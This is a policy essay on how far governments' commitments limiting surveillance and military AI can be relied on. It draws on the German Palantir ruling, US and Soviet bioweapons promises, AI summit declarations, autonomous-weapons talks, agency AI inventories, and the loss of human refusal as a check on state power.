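Since 2017, police in the German state of Hesse have used hessenDATA, a platform built on software from the US company Palantir. It connects previously separate databases, so an officer can start with a name and find linked cars, addresses, phone numbers and acquaintances, including those of witnesses and victims. In 2019 Hamburg passed a law allowing similar analysis but never used it.

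On 16 February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled both laws unconstitutional. It applied the right to control one's own data, which it had derived from the constitution in a 1983 ruling on the census. The judges held that combining data the police already have can be a new intrusion, because it can reveal things about a person that no single file contains.

They required the police to have stronger grounds for more intrusive analysis, but did not forbid the software. The most intrusive kinds require a specific danger to something as important as a person's life or liberty. If a legislature limits the kinds of data and the methods of analysis, it can allow the police to act on weaker grounds.

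The court voided Hamburg's law at once and gave Hesse until 30 September 2023 to write a new one, with tight limits in the meantime. Hesse met the deadline and kept the platform. Other states have since followed its example. Bavaria's police began using Palantir software in 2024, and Baden-Württemberg signed a contract with the company in 2025 before its parliament had passed the law needed to use the software. The Society for Civil Rights, which had organised the original complaints, challenged Bavaria's law in 2025.

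The ruling was binding on states that were not party to the case, which makes it a stronger constraint than a victory over one police force. Those states could also learn from it how to draft a law that might survive a court challenge. More states were using such software after the ruling than before, although under conditions that Hesse's original law did not contain.

All three cases depended on rules about who may sue. Bridges had been close enough to the van to claim that it scanned him. Dutch law allowed organisations to sue on behalf of the public. In Germany, people can challenge a secret surveillance law if they show that it is reasonably likely to affect them. American courts have been stricter. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 by five votes to four, because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it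 could not prove that the government was intercepting their communications. Secrecy, which had helped the Dutch claimants to win, therefore prevented the American case from being heard on its merits.

### Two promises to give up biological weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union made the same promise about biological weapons, so their conduct can be compared. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. The army destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons, on the day it opened for signature, 10 April 1972.

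The Soviet Union then expanded its programme. In the mid-1970s it set up Biopreparat, which worked on weapons under the cover of a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

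The American and Soviet governments had different views of biological weapons' military value. Nixon's advisers doubted that the weapons were much use in battle, because they act slowly and depend on the weather. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and cheap biological ones might appeal most to poorer states. The United States therefore lost little by giving them up. The biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, persuaded Soviet leaders that genetic engineering could produce new kinds of weapon, and his argument also brought money to his field.

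Verification cannot explain the difference, since the convention has no inspectors to check either country. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The lack of inspection may still have encouraged the Soviet breach. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he had believed the Americans had a secret programme too, until he visited their old sites in 1991.

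The United States and the Soviet Union differed most in domestic scrutiny. In March 1968, thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah after a nerve-gas test. Reporters and members of Congress asked about chemical and biological weapons for more than a year afterward, which helped prompt Nixon's review. The deaths of 66 people in Sverdlovsk led to no public inquiry, because the Soviet Union had no free press or independent parliament.

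Scrutiny also exposed an American breach. In 1975 the CIA's director told a Senate committee that an agency scientist had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin after Nixon ordered it destroyed. Later disputes were about the wording of the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 The New York Times reported that the government had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and planned to produce a more potent anthrax. Officials said the work was defensive research, which the convention allows.

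The American commitment had some effect of its own. From 1980 the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of cheating, which gave it a reason to leave the convention and restart its own programme. It spent more on defensive research but stayed in the convention, and in 1990 Congress made it a crime to develop biological weapons. Two cases are too few to show how much of this was due to the promise and how much to the weapons' low value. Keeping such a promise will be far harder for a government that wants a capability as much as the Soviet leaders did than it was for Nixon's successors.

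### Four conditions for a commitment to hold

Governments want surveillance tools more than the United States wanted biological weapons, so these commitments need more support. The cases suggest four conditions, which anyone can check before trusting a promise:

- **Precise wording.** Would lawyers on opposite sides agree on whether a particular act breaks the promise? Bridges won on the questions of who could be on the list and where the van could go, and lost on the vaguer question of proportionality. Judges can make a vague principle precise, but in his case this took more than two and a half years.
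- **Someone with standing to enforce it.** Can a person or group take the government to court without its permission, and without proving something that only the government knows? *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* cites research by Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties outside trade and finance have often failed to achieve their aims, and that enforcement mechanisms are the one feature negotiators could change to make them work better.
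- **Outside access to the facts.** Can an auditor, a reporter or a judge find out what the government is doing? Congress ended the NSA's phone-records programme only after a leak, and towns cancelled licence-plate camera contracts after outsiders had read the search logs.
- **A cost for leaving.** What does the government lose if it drops the promise? The Netherlands could have escaped the SyRI ruling for good only by leaving the European Convention. An expiry date has a similar effect, since Section 702 lapsed when Congress failed to agree on a renewal.

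The conditions support one another. The Soviet Union had signed a fairly precise ban, but nobody inside the country could find out whether the government was complying or enforce the ban. Bridges had the facts he needed because the police van was parked in the street with a sign on it, but he also needed a court that could rule against the police.

A city's promise that its police will use facial recognition "responsibly" would meet none of the conditions. The city could instead pass an ordinance that forbids any search of a face database without a judge's written approval. The ordinance could let any resident sue over violations, require the city auditor to publish the search log every three months, and allow repeal only after a public hearing and two council votes a month apart. The police might still break the ordinance, and the council could still repeal it, but residents would have a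 good chance of finding out in time to object.

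## How far can governments' AI pledges be relied on?

A government's international pledge on AI is weak evidence of how its own police, army and intelligence agencies will use the technology. None of the main declarations since 2023 sets a deadline for a government to change anything or lets outsiders check what it does. Neither the United States nor China supports the latest text on military AI. Pledges about AI companies have led to more action than pledges about the state's own conduct. Domestic promises are a little stronger, because auditors can sometimes test them.

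### Who has signed what

Since 2023 governments have made most of their joint promises about AI at two series of summits. The AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England, deal mainly with companies' most capable models and with sharing the technology's benefits. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) deal with armed forces. The United States has also gathered endorsements for its own declaration on military AI. The information on signatories below comes mainly from the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), Vergun's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023), and *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

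| Pledge | Who endorsed it | Reporting, deadline or check |
|---|---|---|
| US-led declaration on military AI, 2023 | 47 states by November 2023 | States release "appropriate information" |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 states, including the US and China | None |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, later New Zealand | None |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 states, including the US but not China | None |
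| Paris AI summit, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or Britain | None |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | 45 states, without the US or China | Voluntary exchange of information |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund | None |

At Bletchley, governments agreed that AI should be safe and that privacy and human rights needed attention. They placed a "particularly strong responsibility" on the companies developing the most powerful systems, but made no specific promise about their own police or armies. The New Delhi Declaration has three times as many signatories but less content. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and doesn't mention privacy, human rights, policing or war. Its endorsers include China, Iran, Israel, Myanmar, Russia and the United States, and none of them would have to change anything to comply. Fortune's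 *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

The US-led military declaration is more specific. Its ten measures include legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence systems, rigorous testing and safeguards such as the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. The measure on auditing covers only a state's "relevant defense personnel". Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, write that it isn't meant to let anyone outside the defence establishment inspect a system. Shawn Steene is a Pentagon official who helped to develop the declaration. Another measure, on unintended bias, comes almost directly from the Pentagon's 2020 principles. When Pete Hegseth changed what the Pentagon meant by responsible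 AI in January 2026, the other signatories had no procedure for objecting.

REAIM (2026), the latest REAIM text, gives more practical detail than the others. It invites states to keep audit trails, set up ways to report incidents, train operators before they use a system and appoint an official responsible for the subject. But it asks them only to "consider" risk assessments and to share information "where consistent with national security".

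Only 35 of the 85 states at the A Coruña summit signed its declaration on military AI on the day, as Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* compared that figure with about 60 for each earlier text. Ten more states have signed since, so the comparison exaggerates the fall, but the total is still lower. RSIS links the fall to a long delay before the summit and to worse relations between the United States and both China and Europe. Some states may also have disliked the declaration's detail, though nobody has tested that.

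Powerful states have been reluctant to accept limits on AI in nuclear weapons. An expert commission set up through REAIM had recommended a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use these weapons, but the A Coruña text leaves this out. According to RSIS, every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a 2025 General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear risk. Two other Assembly resolutions on military AI, sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea, led to a UN report on states' views and a call for three days of informal talks in Geneva, neither of which is binding.

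### The talks on autonomous weapons

The United States and Russia have worked to keep the rules on AI weapons weak. For more than ten years, the main forum has been a UN convention on conventional weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. In November 2026 its members failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked this, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The members gave their experts two more years to draft a text and will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

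In September The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats had already removed safeguards from the draft, citing documents it had seen and three people familiar with the talks (The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026)). The fullest summary is 谭 (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, by a reporter for Xinhua, China's state news agency, which has its own reasons to publicise American misconduct. According to 谭, the deleted clauses would have required systems to work predictably and reliably, and humans to review targets chosen by AI before a strike. Each of the two countries sent about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had.

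The draft had no legal force, so the effort would be surprising if pledges were worthless. The two governments evidently thought the words could cause them trouble later, perhaps by becoming a treaty.

National policy was changing too. Xinhua reports that in June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The existing directive contains requirements on human judgement similar to those the diplomats deleted. By late September the administration had not published a new version.

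### The Manchester Compact and China's proposals

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants the group to adopt a "Manchester Compact". The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage risks, and the public should be confident that AI does good.

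These aims include reporting and outside checks, which would make the compact stronger than every declaration in the table. But the reports and checks concern developers. The British government could sign the compact and keep expanding live facial recognition, because the police officers in the van still control the software.

Burnham faces a hard negotiation. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, mentions American reservations, China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable.

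China uses similar official language. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to remain under human control and for respect for personal privacy. In July 2025 China published an action plan and proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. None of this limits how Chinese police use facial recognition, because "human control" can mean control by the state's own officials. Britain and China could therefore sign the same pledge while disagreeing about who should be able to refuse a use of AI.

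### Scores for keeping summit promises

The G7 and G20 Research Groups at the University of Toronto have tried for years to measure whether governments keep their summit promises, including those about AI. They choose some of the promises from each summit and look for evidence of what every member did in the following months. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite. The researchers convert the average to a percentage, with −1 as 0%, 0 as 50% and +1 as 100%. Across all subjects, G7 members have averaged roughly 75% and G20 members about 70%.

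The percentages look better than the conduct behind them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 governments promise to make public AI systems transparent. Eight comply fully, ten partly and two not at all:

average = (8 − 2) / 20 = 0.3, which converts to (0.3 + 1) / 2 = 65%

A headline of 65% would suggest that most governments kept the promise, although only 40% did.

Vague promises score well for compliance, because a government that promised to "promote" trustworthy AI may be counted as compliant for publishing a new strategy or funding a grant, whatever its police do. The researchers who score compliance rely on public evidence, so they can't assess secret programmes. They also don't estimate what governments would have done without the promise.

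### Inventories of the government's own AI

Lists of the AI systems that agencies use are a better test of governments' pledges than speeches are. In December 2020, an executive order by President Trump required US federal agencies to publish an annual inventory of their unclassified uses of AI, and Congress later wrote a similar requirement into law. The combined list had more than 2,000 entries in 2024 and more than 3,000 in 2025, though some of that growth is probably due to better reporting.

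US agencies' lists of their AI uses have been unreliable. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office reported that 20 of the 23 civilian agencies it reviewed had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, but that 15 of those 20 inventories contained incomplete or inaccurate data. The Department of Homeland Security also left ICE's facial recognition out of its inventory.

The largest gap in the agencies' AI inventories is legal, because the inventory rule exempts the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national-security uses elsewhere. The inventories can include an agency's chatbot for staff questions, but not software that ranks suspects for the National Security Agency. Even so, auditors found the errors in the inventories only because the agencies had promised something specific enough to check.

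### Inferring AI use from public documents

Researchers don't have to depend on what governments choose to report. In 1954 the economist Armen Alchian used share prices to work out that lithium was the fuel of the new hydrogen bomb. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) cite his work in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* and take a similar approach, looking for traces of AI-written text in documents that governments publish.

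The sample contains 3,068 documents from four American and six Chinese sources, including a US Army journal and China's internet regulator. The documents date from 2021, before the public had tools like ChatGPT, and from 2024 to April 2026. Pangram, a commercial software program, estimated the fraction of each document that AI had written.

In 2021 the average was close to zero for every source. By 2026 it was 0.07 for the Chinese sources and 0.05 for the American ones, with wide margins of error, and four of the ten sources had a statistically significant signal. China's internet regulator, which writes many of the country's rules on AI, had the highest score, 0.13. The US Army journal scored 0.10, while the White House science office and AI-related entries in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette, had no signal.

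Some of these results rest on very few documents, and the White House office contributed only five in 2026. Detection software can make mistakes, especially across languages, and the company behind Pangram helped pay for the study. More importantly, the method only detects AI that helps officials write, so checking a police force's press releases would not reveal whether it uses AI to search a million faces a day.

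One advantage of testing an agency's publications for machine-written text, compared with relying on inventories and procurement records, is that journalists, academics or another government can repeat the test every month without anybody's permission. If an agency reported no use of language models but half its publications seemed to be machine-written, an auditor would have reason to investigate it first.

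### Four pledges against the four conditions

The last section gave four conditions for a commitment to hold: precise wording, someone able to enforce it, outside access to the facts, and consequences for leaving. The table applies them to three of the international texts and to the American inventory rule.

| Pledge | Precise wording | Enforcer | Outside access | Cost for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
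| New Delhi Declaration | No. States mostly "take note" of voluntary schemes | None | None | None |
| US-led military declaration | Partly. Lawyers could agree on whether staff can switch off a system, but not on "appropriate care" | None outside a state's own defence ministry | Very little. Only defence personnel need to be able to audit | Small. Allies might complain |
| REAIM, A Coruña | Partly. An audit trail exists or it doesn't, but "consider" is no duty | None | Little. States choose what to share | Small |
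| US AI inventories | Mostly. Agencies must publish a list every year | Weak. Auditors can criticise an agency but not punish it | Good for civilian agencies, none for defence and intelligence | Moderate. Part of the duty is in a statute |

The inventory rule does best of the four because outsiders can compare an agency's list with its contracts and find the omissions. It is also the least ambitious, since it doesn't stop an agency from using AI for anything.

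The table gives the conditions equal weight, but for secret systems access to the facts probably matters most, because a court can't enforce a rule if nobody knows that an agency has broken it. The blanks for the New Delhi declaration don't prove bad faith, since its purpose was to spread the benefits of AI, not to restrain police or armies. It would be unfair to call the declaration a failed limit on surveillance, and wrong to cite it as a safeguard.

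### When machines replace people who might refuse

Governments have always needed many people to watch a population or use force against it. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 citizens, and even more informers. The people who do this work can refuse orders, work slowly or talk to a reporter. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament for the leaders of a coup, which then collapsed. Edward Snowden exposed surveillance programmes he had access to as a contractor.

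*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that leaders seeking to seize power illegally have depended on the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and that AI able to replace them would remove this check. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that states have served their citizens' interests partly because they needed citizens' work, taxes and military service, and that AI may make states less dependent on all three.

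A simple formula shows the effect of numbers. If each of n people involved in an abusive programme has a chance r of refusing or leaking in a given year, independently of the others, then

chance that at least one does = 1 − (1 − r)^n

Suppose each person needed to break a government's AI pledge has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of refusing or speaking out. With 5,000 people, the chance that at least one does so is over 99%. If AI lets 50 people do the same work, it is about 5%. The real difference could be greater, since a leader who needs only 50 people can choose the most loyal.

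The formula also exaggerates how well the old check worked. People do not decide independently, and fear or loyalty can keep thousands quiet. The Stasi had an enormous staff but few public leaks for decades. The phone-records programme ran for more than eleven years before Snowden leaked the court order behind it. A single refusal also often changes nothing, because a colleague does the work instead.

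Automation removes the shortage of analysts that used to limit surveillance. In *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) argues that, as a result, only policy and budgets now limit it. His article opens with an imagined American crackdown in which AI-run accounts join protesters' private chat groups and pass on their plans, and he argues that all the technology for this exists. The philosopher Seth Lazar told him that liberties survive for now through "the good fortune of incompetence".

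Automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever software suggests, weakens pledges to keep a human in the loop. Suppose software proposes 600 targets or suspects during a ten-hour shift and one officer must approve each. With only a minute per decision, the officer will tend to accept the software's suggestions. Under the US-led declaration, states should train people to reduce this bias, but training doesn't give the officer more time. A government could keep its promise of human approval in all 600 cases even though the officer had little time to check any of them.

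Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers train their AI models to refuse some requests. But a government can switch to another supplier, as the Pentagon could after its dispute with Anthropic. It can also retrain a model that it runs itself, but it can't alter an officer who refuses an order in the same way.

### Cheaper oversight

AI can also make it easier to supervise the state. Federal agents ran about 60,000 facial recognition searches before training was compulsory. An auditor who spent five minutes on each would need 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. A language model could compare them all with the case files in a day and pass the suspicious ones to a person. Judges and inspectors may gain the most, because they usually have far fewer staff than the agencies they oversee.

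Agencies can also use software to enforce a rule before anyone breaks it, as the FBI did when it changed the default settings for Section 702 searches. A face-matching program could refuse to run until an officer enters the number of a judge's order. People ignore rules when they are in a hurry, but the program would still require the number unless someone with the right access changed it.

Overseers can use these tools only on records that exist and that they are allowed to see. An agency can decide for itself to buy AI that analyses the public, but a court or auditor can see the agency's logs only if the agency or a law opens them. Most of the agencies in the facial recognition audits lacked complete records. Cheaper analysis mainly helps the agencies unless their overseers have a right of access, in which case it could help both equally, although no country has yet shown this at scale.

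### What pledges are good for

Weak pledges can lead to stronger institutions. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and leading AI companies as discussing the safety testing of new models on the second day at Bletchley. China, which had signed the declaration the day before, is not on the list. Britain turned its AI taskforce into a permanent institute that tests models, now called the AI Security Institute. It has survived a change of governing party, and it briefed Burnham on the risks before he proposed the compact. The summit gave the institute a public purpose that later ministers would have found awkward to abandon, though Britain might have founded it anyway, since the taskforce already existed.

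Pledges can also become law. The UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 as a non-binding statement, and two binding covenants based on it took effect in 1976. Pledges on AI led to law faster. Governments agreed on AI principles in 2019 through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The EU then took much of its legal definition of AI from the OECD's, and the Council of Europe's AI treaty followed in 2024.

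A government may also use a pledge to put off a law. Britain intends to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). At the weapons talks, the United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. Whether a pledge leads to a law or replaces one probably depends on what voters and legislatures do afterwards.

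Critics at home can quote a pledge against the government that made it. Simmons's survey experiment on the torture convention suggests that this can change public opinion, though civil-liberties groups had no success when they quoted the Department of Homeland Security's directive against ICE's face-scanning app. Critics need precise wording to quote, so a promise to keep audit trails would help them far more than a promise to "take note" of a voluntary scheme.

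### Verification and limits in contracts

States can't easily check one another's use of AI. Inspectors can count missile silos, and seismometers can detect underground nuclear tests, but the same data centre can run both weather forecasts and facial recognition. The A Coruña text suggests visits to facilities only where they are feasible and consistent with national security. A country that allowed such visits would also risk revealing how its defences work.

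Checks by a country's own institutions are more realistic. Parliamentary auditors or judges with security clearance could inspect military and intelligence systems and publish totals, such as how many people an agency searched for and how often the match was wrong. Governments could then agree to publish the same totals on the same date each year, so a missing report would be obvious. But voluntary reporting tends to decline. More than 100 states a year once reported arms sales to the UN's register of conventional weapons, and far fewer do now.

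Governments can limit themselves more directly through the contracts for the systems they buy. A police force that promises to use face matching only for serious crimes could list those crimes in the contract and require the software to reject other searches. The contract could also require that a copy of each search record go directly to an outside auditor, and it could end after two years unless the council votes to renew it. The auditor can't rely on the supplier for these records, because a supplier has little reason to report its best customer and, like Anthropic at the Pentagon, may not see how the customer uses its product. But if the agency and its supplier are the only parties to the contract, they can agree to change it at any time.

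Legislatures can close that gap by making funding conditional on the limits. If a parliament forbids spending on any face-matching system without such records, buying one without them is unlawful, and the supplier risks not being paid. Congress's ban on spending money to move Guantánamo's prisoners held even though President Obama openly opposed it.
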